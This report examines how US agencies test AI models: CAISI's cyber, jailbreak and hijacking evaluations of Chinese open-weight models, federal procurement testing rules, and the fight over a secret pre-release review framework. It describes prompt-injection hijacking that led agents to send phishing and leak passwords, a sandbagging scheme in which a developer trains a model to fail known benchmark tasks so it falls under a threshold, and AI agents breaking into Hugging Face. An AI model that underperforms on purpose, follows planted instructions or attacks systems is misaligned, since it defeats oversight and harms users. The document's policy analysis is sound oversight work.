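The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. The model gets a version of V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, with a known flaw and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark covers 41 flaws, and the model earns flags for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. Kimi K3 got 32% of the flags and GLM-5.2 got 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

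CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, published six days earlier, had given that model a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench. The difference is small, and some detail of the setup may have changed, but it is a good reason not to give much weight to gaps of two or three points.

The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Within a limit of 100 million tokens, the models got this far on average:

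| | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| **Best American models** | 28.5 |
| **Kimi K3** | 17 |
| **GLM-5.2** | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the most capable closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, but one success shows that it can complete the attack. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They also noted that nobody defends the simulated network, that the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and that the designers deliberately left a path through the network.

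### GLM-5.3 and the six-month assumption

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 and published its weights two weeks later. CAISI's assessment followed on September 17. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Their own analysis was more alarming. They found that GLM-5.3 was good at building complete attacks without human help, as was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April.

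This finding soon reached Congress. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited both CAISI and Anthropic in a joint report on Chinese models. The chairmen concluded that people can no longer assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity.

Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the private testing firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an openly available model.

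The gap looks shorter in writing exploits. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench. CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview. If the two setups were similar, GLM-5.3 nearly matched a four-month-old American model at this task. But a developer's own score deserves some doubt, and Z.ai's figures put the newer Mythos 5 far ahead, at 78.0%.

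The chairmen are probably right about exploits, but wrong if they mean hacking in general. The word "safely" is the bigger problem in the old assumption, because six months help little if defenders don't use them.

### Safeguards against misuse

A federal evaluation published in September 2025 tested whether three DeepSeek models would refuse harmful requests. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure of the three, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

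GLM-5.2 did much better, at least on direct requests. CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, such as sabotage or evading a company's defenses, and tried 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of the requests even with the most effective jailbreak. That jailbreak also tended to make its answers less detailed, so an attacker who got past a refusal often gained little.

By contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI simply gave it hacking work, in ten ExploitBench tasks limited to 300 messages each. It seems to have learned to recognize requests that sound criminal, and an attacker can easily leave out any sign of criminal intent. Kimi K3's safeguards also didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint test.

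GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, and gave more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a lot to gain from this comparison, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 make the findings easy to believe.

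All these figures understate the risk, because training all the refusals out of GLM-5.3 would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control what people did with the model once the weights were public.

Weak safeguards can also help defenders, who make many of the same requests as attackers when they analyze an attack. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because American models had declined to help.

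### Hijacking

The early DeepSeek models were also easy to hijack. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their work than agents running on frontier American models. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

By the summer of 2026, CAISI had put 31 publicly known attacks into emails, calendar events and documents, and none had hijacked GLM-5.2. For each model, CAISI chose the best attack on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another, as a careful attacker would.

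Public attacks are a fairly easy test because a developer can train a model to resist them, so CAISI also used an automated system that keeps generating new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. For a company that wants an agent to read its email, this result is more relevant than the one from public attacks. It is a rough guide, though, because the test covered only one attack goal and one route.

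### Political slant

CAISI has tested for political slant less consistently. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The December report is more informative because CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking its questions in several languages. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, about the same as R1-0528. It agreed with only 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. Testing only in English would have missed most of the slant. CAISI had enlarged its question set, so these percentages aren't comparable with the September results.

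CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no political tests, although the AI Action Plan had asked it to study this subject. CAISI may have unpublished results, or it may have spent its small budget on hacking tests instead, which would be a sensible choice.

### Cost and adoption

In September 2025, CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks, despite DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap. But in an evaluation seven months later, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

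Part of the reason for such a wide range is the price list, in dollars per million tokens:

| | New input | Repeated input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 1.74 | 0.0145 | 3.48 |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | 0.75 | 0.075 | 4.50 |

An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, so most of its input is repeated. A job with 100,000 tokens of new input, 2 million of repeated input and 50,000 of output would cost about $0.38 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $0.45 with GPT-5.4 mini. But summarizing a 100,000-token document in 2,000 tokens would cost about $0.18 with DeepSeek and $0.08 with GPT-5.4 mini. The models also use different numbers of tokens for the same task, which CAISI's comparison took into account.

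Cost matters for security because it affects how many American companies build on Chinese models. CAISI has tried to measure this adoption by counting downloads. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point after release.

Downloads are a poor measure of use because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and serve millions of customers with it. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of the use of Chinese models in the American economy is hard to track.

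### Are the reports fair?

The September 2025 DeepSeek report is the easiest to criticize. Commerce Secretary Lutnick used it to announce that "American AI dominates" and to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The report compared DeepSeek's models, all of them open, with four American models, three of which were closed.

The choice of American model for comparison makes a large difference. In the scores CAISI published in December, DeepSeek V3.1 did better than gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the group, on six of the eight benchmarks and worse on the two hacking tests. A company that wanted to run a model on its own computers could reasonably have preferred DeepSeek's.

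The best American models, open or closed, are the right comparison for measuring a security gap. The problem was mostly that Lutnick drew a commercial conclusion from that comparison.

In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' filters on and the Chinese models without any added filters. This matches how people get them, since a downloaded model comes without a filter. But Z.ai may run filters on its own service, and CAISI warned that tests there could give different results.

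Private tests are a more serious difficulty because outsiders can't check them. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 34 points behind GPT-5.5 on the private PortBench, but only 7 points behind on the public SWE-bench Verified. The more likely explanation is that PortBench is harder and separates strong models better, since OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.4 mini, also scored much lower on PortBench (41%) than on SWE-bench Verified (73%). The other possibility is that both DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.4 mini were trained on public test questions.

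CAISI has a good answer to the suspicion that it picks tests that Chinese models fail. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing DeepSeek V4 Pro's results. It also repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests and got the same score, so a faulty setup probably didn't lower the model's scores. In GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai because scores were 5–10% lower without it. PortBench would still be more convincing if an outside group could examine it confidentially.

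The last criticism is that the center has a reason to find the United States ahead of its competitors. The center is part of the US government, and NIST lists assessing "the state of international SI competition" among its duties, along with testing for security risks.

The 2026 reports show little sign of bias against Chinese models. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was usually cheaper than the American model it had selected as the most cost-competitive available, and that no public attack could hijack GLM-5.2. Britain's institute and Epoch AI, which are not part of the Commerce Department, have estimated lags about as long as CAISI's. Any bias is more likely to be in what CAISI publishes than in its numbers. It has published a detailed account of how GLM-5.2 responds to requests for malware, but no federal report of that kind is devoted to a recent American model.

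### The models that the order is aimed at

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes a table of scores for three closed American models, one of them Mythos Preview, the model that led to EO 14409. They are in percent, with standard errors:

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ExploitBench** | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 21.4 ± 0.9 |
| **CTF-Archive-Diamond** | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |
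| **PortBench** | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 41.7 ± 4.5 |

Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits, but GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on the capture-the-flag problems, though that difference could be chance. Which models the government should review can therefore depend on which of two reasonable hacking tests it uses. A 50% threshold would cover only Mythos Preview if the NSA's classified benchmark resembles ExploitBench, but would cover both models and narrowly miss Opus 4.8 if it resembles CTF-Archive-Diamond.

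These scores are probably minimums. CAISI switched off the developers' outer filters but left the models' own trained refusals in place, and it limited each ExploitBench task to 300 messages. An attacker with stolen weights could remove the refusals and use more messages.

The published tests are also old. Anthropic and OpenAI have released several stronger models since, and the NSA has published no results. Outsiders can't tell which models are above the threshold, or by how much. The tests also don't show how the best American models would perform against a network monitored by a security team, or how much they would help someone with little skill. On biological weapons, CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives only how often the American models answered sensitive questions and in how much detail.

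## How does the government test AI systems it uses itself?

The government has used its power as a customer to require AI testing, but unevenly. President Trump ordered the national security agencies to test the AI they adopt, but their methods aren't public. Civilian agencies must test AI before deployment only if its use could seriously affect people's rights or safety. Recent federal guidance for AI vendors focuses more on political neutrality than on security.

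### The national security memorandum

Trump signed NSPM-11, "Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise", on June 5, 2026. It covers the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that use national security systems. Section 2(c) requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" (TEVV).

The memorandum doesn't define testing, evaluation, verification or validation, but engineers generally use the words to mean different things. Suppose the Army buys a model that finds trucks in satellite images. Testing means running it on images where the answer is known, and evaluation means judging whether the results are good enough for the mission. Verification checks the model against its written specification, such as finding 95% of trucks. Validation checks whether it helps analysts with their real work. The model could pass verification but fail validation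 if the specification was written for clear desert images and the analysts mostly work with cloudy forest ones.

Trump defined the qualities that agencies should look for. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one keeps performing outside them. A controllable system is one that people can monitor and correct. These three qualities are fairly practical to test. Steerability is harder to test because its definition refers to shaping a system's "internal behavior", and testers who see only a model's answers have to guess what is happening inside it.

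The memorandum names no central tester, so each agency is apparently responsible for its own systems. Officials did have to write common rules:

- The Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, had until September 3 to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems.
- The Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War and the NSA Director had until October 3 to write a joint strategy with baseline AI security practices.
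- The same officials had until October 3 to submit standard TEVV methods for White House review.

None of these documents appears to be public as of early December 2026, and the memorandum calls for publishing the test methods only "where appropriate". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an agency repeatedly attacks a new chatbot to test it or only reads the vendor's test report.

Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) connects the memorandum's contract provisions to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The rule on changes also keeps test results useful for longer, because the vendor can't quietly replace the model. However, a vendor that discovers a new way to hijack its model may have to wait for approval before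 installing the fix.

Under NSPM-11, agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can waive this rule for up to a year where national security requires it, for example to keep a testing arrangement going. They must report each waiver to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days, and can't delegate the report.

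A waiver lets an agency keep a supplier, but it doesn't excuse the agency from testing the supplier's AI. The public text has no explicit exemption from testing, although the classified annex could contain some. The word "appropriate" in the security requirement also leaves agencies a lot of discretion.

Klare sees the testing requirement as part of a more cautious approach to AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) disagrees, as the title of its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) makes clear. EPIC is mainly concerned with civil liberties, and a system that passes every security test can still be used for unlawful surveillance. Klare's reading is reasonable on security alone, but the strength of the requirement depends on the tests, which are secret.

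### CAISI and USAi

On the civilian side, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, runs a platform called USAi. Federal employees can use it to try AI models from different companies before their agency decides what to buy.

In a memorandum of understanding announced on March 18, 2026, CAISI agreed to help GSA evaluate AI models for government use (NIST, *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, 2026). The agreement covers performance, security and functionality in employees' actual work. According to GSA, CAISI provides tools and advice on methods, including how to choose and interpret benchmarks. The two agencies also planned to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies to use in their own tests.

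Testing on real work is valuable because general benchmarks can be misleading. The model that writes the best code may be poor at reading an old scanned pension form. An agency could give several models 500 applications that its staff have already decided and count each model's errors. It could also hide malicious instructions in some of the applications to see which models follow them.

CAISI's role is to help GSA with its evaluations, and neither announcement gives CAISI the power to approve or reject a model. As of early December, CAISI's news page on the NIST website listed nothing about USAi after the March agreement. The work may have continued privately, but there is no public evidence yet that it has kept a weak model off the platform.

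### The budget office's rules

The main rule for civilian agencies' use of AI is OMB's memorandum M-25-21, which the White House (2025) released in April 2025 with a companion memorandum on buying AI. OMB rescinded the Biden administration's version but kept the idea of extra checks for risky uses. Under NSPM-11, officials are to keep the rules for national security systems consistent with M-25-21 where appropriate.

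The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and assess its likely impact. If the vendor won't share the model, the agency can query the system and study its answers. The agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in writing, for instance if they would seriously obstruct critical operations.

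This approach bases testing on how a system is used. A chatbot that drafts letters to retirees probably isn't high-impact, but it becomes high-impact if officials rely on it to decide who gets a pension. This makes sense for protecting people from bad decisions but works less well for security, because an attacker can hijack the chatbot just as easily when it only drafts letters, and may reach the same files through it.

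OMB's newest AI memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), is about neutrality. It gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to require compliance with its principles in contracts for language models and to let employees report answers that violate them. Hickok (2026) criticized the memorandum in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

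The Pentagon followed with contract templates on October 20, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The templates specify what documents a vendor must submit to show its model is neutral. The Pentagon could use a similar template for resistance to hijacking, since hijacking is a more serious danger than bias for an agent with access to military files.

In January 2026, OMB loosened a general rule on software security by rescinding two memoranda that had required agencies to collect vendors' assurances about secure software development (Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). Agencies can still ask for these assurances, but each agency may now ask vendors different questions.

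### GSA's contract clause

Under GSA's new contract clause for language models, which took effect on October 19, 2026, the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It can also suspend use of the model at any time. GSA could therefore start testing for hijacking without writing a new rule, but the clause doesn't require it to test anything.

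Vendors have seven days to report material changes that weaken a model's safeguards. If an agency's 1,400 employees each send the model ten requests a day, they could send 70,000 requests over five working days before the agency learns of the change. NSPM-11 is stricter because it calls for approval of material changes to the systems that national security agencies depend on.

The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), notes that contractors must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. The clause overrides a vendor's conflicting terms of service, which might otherwise forbid a customer from attacking the model to test it. It doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally, so a consulting firm could use an untested model to help write a report for an agency, provided the agency's data doesn't pass through the model.

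### What FedRAMP checks

Most agencies use AI models through a cloud service. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the General Services Administration runs, gives agencies a common way to check the security of these services. Assessors check, for example, who can log in, how the provider encrypts data, how quickly it patches its software and whether it keeps good records of activity. An agency official then signs an authorization to operate, accepting the remaining risk. Other agencies can reuse most of this work.

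These checks protect an agency's data from someone who breaks into the provider's servers, but they reveal much less about the model running there. For example, a hijacked AI agent can use an employee's permissions to send a personnel file outside the agency through its mail server, even while the login system, encryption and activity log all work as intended.

A FedRAMP authorization isn't evidence that a model lacks a backdoor, gives accurate answers or refuses dangerous requests. A cloud company with excellent security can host an open-weight model that someone else trained badly or maliciously.

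### From the vendor to an employee's desk

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles federal employees' pensions, is a good example of how widely civilian agencies use these systems. More than 70% of its staff already use language models, according to Jamison (2026), in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*. Suppose a similar agency wants a new model to help decide pension applications. The order can vary, but the checks would look roughly like this:

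| Check | What it covers | Who signs or decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Before release** | The developer's own tests; federal review if the developer agrees | The developer |
| **Trial on USAi (optional)** | How well the model does the agency's work | No public sign-off requirement |
| **Cloud security** | The service that runs the model | The agency's authorizing official |
| **Contract** | Data protection, notices, neutrality, the right to test | The contracting officer |
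| **Intended use** | Testing and an impact assessment, because pension decisions are high-impact | The agency; its chief AI officer signs any waiver |
| **After deployment** | Vendor notices, complaints from employees, any automated tests | The agency, which can suspend the model |

Several people sign off on parts of the system, but no public rule in this chain specifically requires anyone to certify that the model resists hijacking. A careful agency would test for this anyway, but a small one with no AI specialists might easily assume that the cloud authorization covered it, because officials describe both as "security".

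### Comparison with pre-release review

| | Pre-release review | National security purchases | Civilian purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is testing mandatory?** | No | Yes, for the agencies | Only for high-impact uses |
| **Main question** | Could the model help attackers? | Will it work dependably under government control? | Is it good enough for this use? |
| **What testers examine** | The model, often with weaker safeguards | The system the agency will use | The system the agency will use |
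| **Who sees the results** | Government testers, and the developer where secrecy allows | The agency and officials with clearance | The agency, and vendors if it shares them |

Testing how well a model can hack doesn't show whether an agency can safely use it. A model that is excellent at hacking might also be a dependable office assistant, and one far too weak at hacking for the NSA to designate could still leak every file it can open. No public rule requires developers to go through review under EO 14409 before selling to an agency, so a developer could decline the review and still win a contract.

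The NSA has a role in both reviewing models before release and testing AI systems bought for national security use. If its staff find during a review that a model is easy to hijack, the agencies about to buy that model should hear about it. It is unclear whether they would, because the terms of a review can limit how the government uses what it learns.

### Do federal purchases change the models everyone else buys?

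Federal purchasing requirements could change the AI models that vendors sell to everyone, but there is little evidence that they have. The best argument that they do comes from GSA's clause, which requires vendors to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" their models to answer factual questions accurately. Retraining a model is expensive, so a vendor that did it for the government would probably sell the improved version to everyone. But configuring a model is cheaper, and a vendor can give federal customers different instructions and filters without changing its commercial product.

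Companies have already made separate versions of their models for government. In 2025, for example, Anthropic introduced Claude Gov models for national security customers. These models refuse less often when working with classified material. NSPM-11 explicitly allows customized technology where a commercial product isn't suitable.

Vendors' objections to the clause are weak evidence that they expected it to affect them. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major concerns about a draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). But a company might object just because it would have to maintain a second version of its product or do more paperwork. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said even the final clause could make it harder for companies to take part in the public sector market (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). That suggests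 some vendors might give up federal sales rather than change their main product.

After two rounds of comments, GSA also removed most of the neutrality language from the clause. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, said the changes reflected how "unworkable" the requirement was. In this case, the purchasing rules seem to have had less effect on the models than vendors and other critics have had on the rules.

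There is better evidence that voluntary testing improves commercial products. CAISI has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to fix weaknesses in products they sell to everyone. The clause has been in force for less than two months, so it may be too early to see a similar effect from purchasing. No public case shows a developer changing its commercial model after failing a federal customer's test, which would be a clear sign of that effect.

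## How much of the testing is public, and should more be?

The government publishes a lot about how it tests AI models and what it finds in Chinese ones. It publishes very little about American models and has refused to release the August framework. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but most don't apply to the rules for taking part.

| | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| **CAISI's general methods** | Anyone |
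| **CAISI's reports on Chinese models** | Anyone |
| **Tests of American models before release** | The government and the developer, apart from a few scores and companies' own accounts |
| **The NSA's benchmark and threshold** | Officials with clearance, and developers where agencies think it appropriate |
| **The August framework** | Officials and the companies they invited to read it |
| **The names of trusted partners** | Officials and the developer concerned |

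### The halt to CAISI's reports

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to pause publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out EO 14409, according to Gizmodo's summary of a June 9 Wall Street Journal story. CAISI would keep testing models internally. Officials were increasingly worried that people would misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

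Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on June 26 in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that outside researchers build on its findings and that its DeepSeek reports help American businesses avoid unsafe models. He also praised the NSA's expertise and acknowledged that adversaries might steal American technology.

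It is unclear what the halt stopped. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report 38 days after the Journal's story, and two more reports on Chinese models by mid-September. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) states that the center "has stopped publishing its research", which is too broad. It also says that Congress began asking in August why CAISI no longer reported on how safely certain systems performed, so the complaint may mainly concern American models. But CAISI's last reports devoted to American models date from 2024, long before the reported instruction. The instruction may have stopped reports still in preparation, or officials may have lifted it after a few weeks for Chinese models only.

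The public now learns about tests of American models mostly from their developers. For example, Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Google's statement doesn't include what the testers found.

### From the framework to a lawsuit

On August 4, officials went through the finished framework with companies. Three sources said that day that the White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). EO 14409 doesn't require publication.

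Accounts of who saw the framework differ slightly. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" at the meeting. A month later, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from their conversations. Both accounts could be true if officials included only a few small companies.

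Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. A White House official had defended the secrecy the day before the meeting, saying that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That remark later became important in court.

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask for federal records, and agencies must release them unless an exemption applies. On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked the Treasury, ONCD, Commerce's export bureau and the White House science office for the text of the framework, the names of the companies taking part, and the legal authority for it. It asked for the same information about the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse. Ten days later, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points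 and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources".

Protect Democracy sued the four agencies on September 1 and asked the court to order them to produce the records by September 30. Its *Complaint* (2026) states that the group is not seeking the classified benchmark or threshold.

Eight days later, 28 organizations urged Trump to release the framework. They included the free-market R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity as well as Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

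The first records arrived in mid-September, when the White House science office sent Protect Democracy 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. The AI critic Gary Marcus read them and learned little except that Kratsios and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were involved in the discussions (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. Despite the agreement, ONCD declined to produce the key documents on October 30, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

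### What ONCD withheld

ONCD answered for all four agencies and withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. It included a "Vaughn index", a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal grounds. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the list:

| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
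| **"Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models"** | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| **Draft executive order on AI security** | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| **28 messages to AI developers about trusted partners** | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Even these short descriptions are informative. At seven pages, the framework probably leaves a lot to officials' judgment or to other documents.

In Bot Mutiny's paraphrase, the 28 messages identify partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. This is fairly good evidence that the government approves partners rather than just receiving a list of them, which OpenAI's June statement left unclear. The earliest message is from the day before OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6.

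When asked for the legal authority behind the framework and GOLD EAGLE, the government cited only the draft order, which contains discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government may have no separate legal opinion, or it may have missed one in its search. The request also covered the terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE, but the index lists none.

### The four exemptions

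- **Exemption 1** protects properly classified national security information. ONCD wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That is hard to square with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. The remark doesn't settle the question, because an agency can classify a record after someone requests it if a senior official approves.
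- **Exemption 3** protects information that another law keeps secret. ONCD relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to share information about cyber threats by protecting it from disclosure. The government's own procedure for reviewing models doesn't look like information of that kind.
- **Exemption 4** protects confidential business information. It seems to fit the partner records well, because ONCD says the names come from confidential customer lists that it received from developers.
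- **Exemption 5** protects privileged records, such as legal advice, internal deliberations and communications with the president. A draft order that includes lawyers' discussions is a typical example. The framework is a much less natural fit because it is finished and outside companies have read it.

ONCD also said that it could not separate out any part for release. FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate, as Protect Democracy (2026) pointed out in its August requests. The government has done this with sensitive records before. For example, the CIA released a redacted version of a senators' letter to the heads of national intelligence and the CIA, according to a Department of Justice (2025) case summary. Some of the framework could probably be released in the same way, since EO 14409 already discloses its purpose and the 30-day limit.

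Judges decide FOIA disputes afresh, read the exemptions narrowly and make the agency justify its decision, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in another case. But agencies can often win with a written statement, which is enough, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025), if it gives reasonably specific reasons that logically fit the exemption and there is no contrary evidence or sign of bad faith. Protect Democracy could use the August remark as contrary evidence, and the judge could read the seven pages in private. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by November 6. Protect Democracy seems more likely to win release of part of the framework than of the partners' names.

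The government took 12 weeks to give this answer and gave it only after a lawsuit. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* reports that the federal backlog of FOIA requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025 and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. Developers can release several new models in that time, so FOIA is a poor way to check individual releases even when requests succeed.

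### The case for secrecy

Leaked test questions can do more harm than letting a model memorize the answers, because a developer that wants to avoid designation would prefer a low score. Suppose the NSA's benchmark has 200 tasks and a threshold of 50%, and a model can solve 60% of the tasks. Its developer learns what 40 of the tasks are and trains the model to fail them. The model still solves 60% of the other 160, which is 96 tasks, so its score falls to

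96 ÷ 200 = 48%

The model avoids designation while keeping almost all of its hacking ability. This is a strong reason to keep the tasks secret, and perhaps the exact threshold too.

Detailed results can also help attackers. If the NSA reported that a model had taken over a common type of industrial controller, criminals would know where to look for a flaw, and operators can take years to replace such equipment. A bare score reveals much less. CAISI published Mythos Preview's score on building exploits, which is probably of little use to a criminal without access to the model.

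The names of trusted partners are sensitive for a different reason: a public list would help a thief find the partner with the weakest security. If 20 of OpenAI's customers have access to an unreleased model, a thief who wants to use it could break into one of them instead of OpenAI. This reason mostly disappears once the model is on general sale.

Confidentiality probably also helps testers get better access. Developers have given CAISI models with weaker safeguards or none, and they might be less willing to do so if a bad result could appear in the news just before they sold shares to the public. But Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with CAISI after it published its 2024 reports on their models, so publication doesn't always end cooperation.

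Finally, officials can revise a private framework quickly as models improve. If the framework were public, each change would bring lobbying and perhaps lawsuits. This flexibility helps the government, but developers planning a release need rules that don't change without warning.

### The case for publication

One reason to make more of the testing public is that outsiders can find mistakes. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published a 37-page report on what had gone wrong. The independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, using about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how some 700 AI agents took part in the attack. Protect Democracy argues that people trying to prevent a repeat can't tell whether the federal review tests for this kind of failure. If the review has a gap, the people best able to notice it may not know about it.

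Smaller developers would also benefit from seeing the rules. The 28 organizations warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could strengthen those companies' hold on the market and their influence over regulators. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes the same argument. The effect is probably small today because few small companies have a model near the frontier. If officials later extend the framework to open-weight models, the developers of those models will have had no chance to point out problems.

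Secrecy makes favoritism hard to detect. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, published on Protect Democracy's website, Allen (2026) writes that the administration has a history of pitting companies against one another and has retaliated against AI companies. Deana El-Mallawany, a lawyer for the group, called secret rules "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". The group campaigns against authoritarian government, so it's likely to be suspicious, but the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes the concern reasonable. If the criteria were published, a bank that didn't get early access could check whether it met them, and honest officials could use them to answer false accusations.

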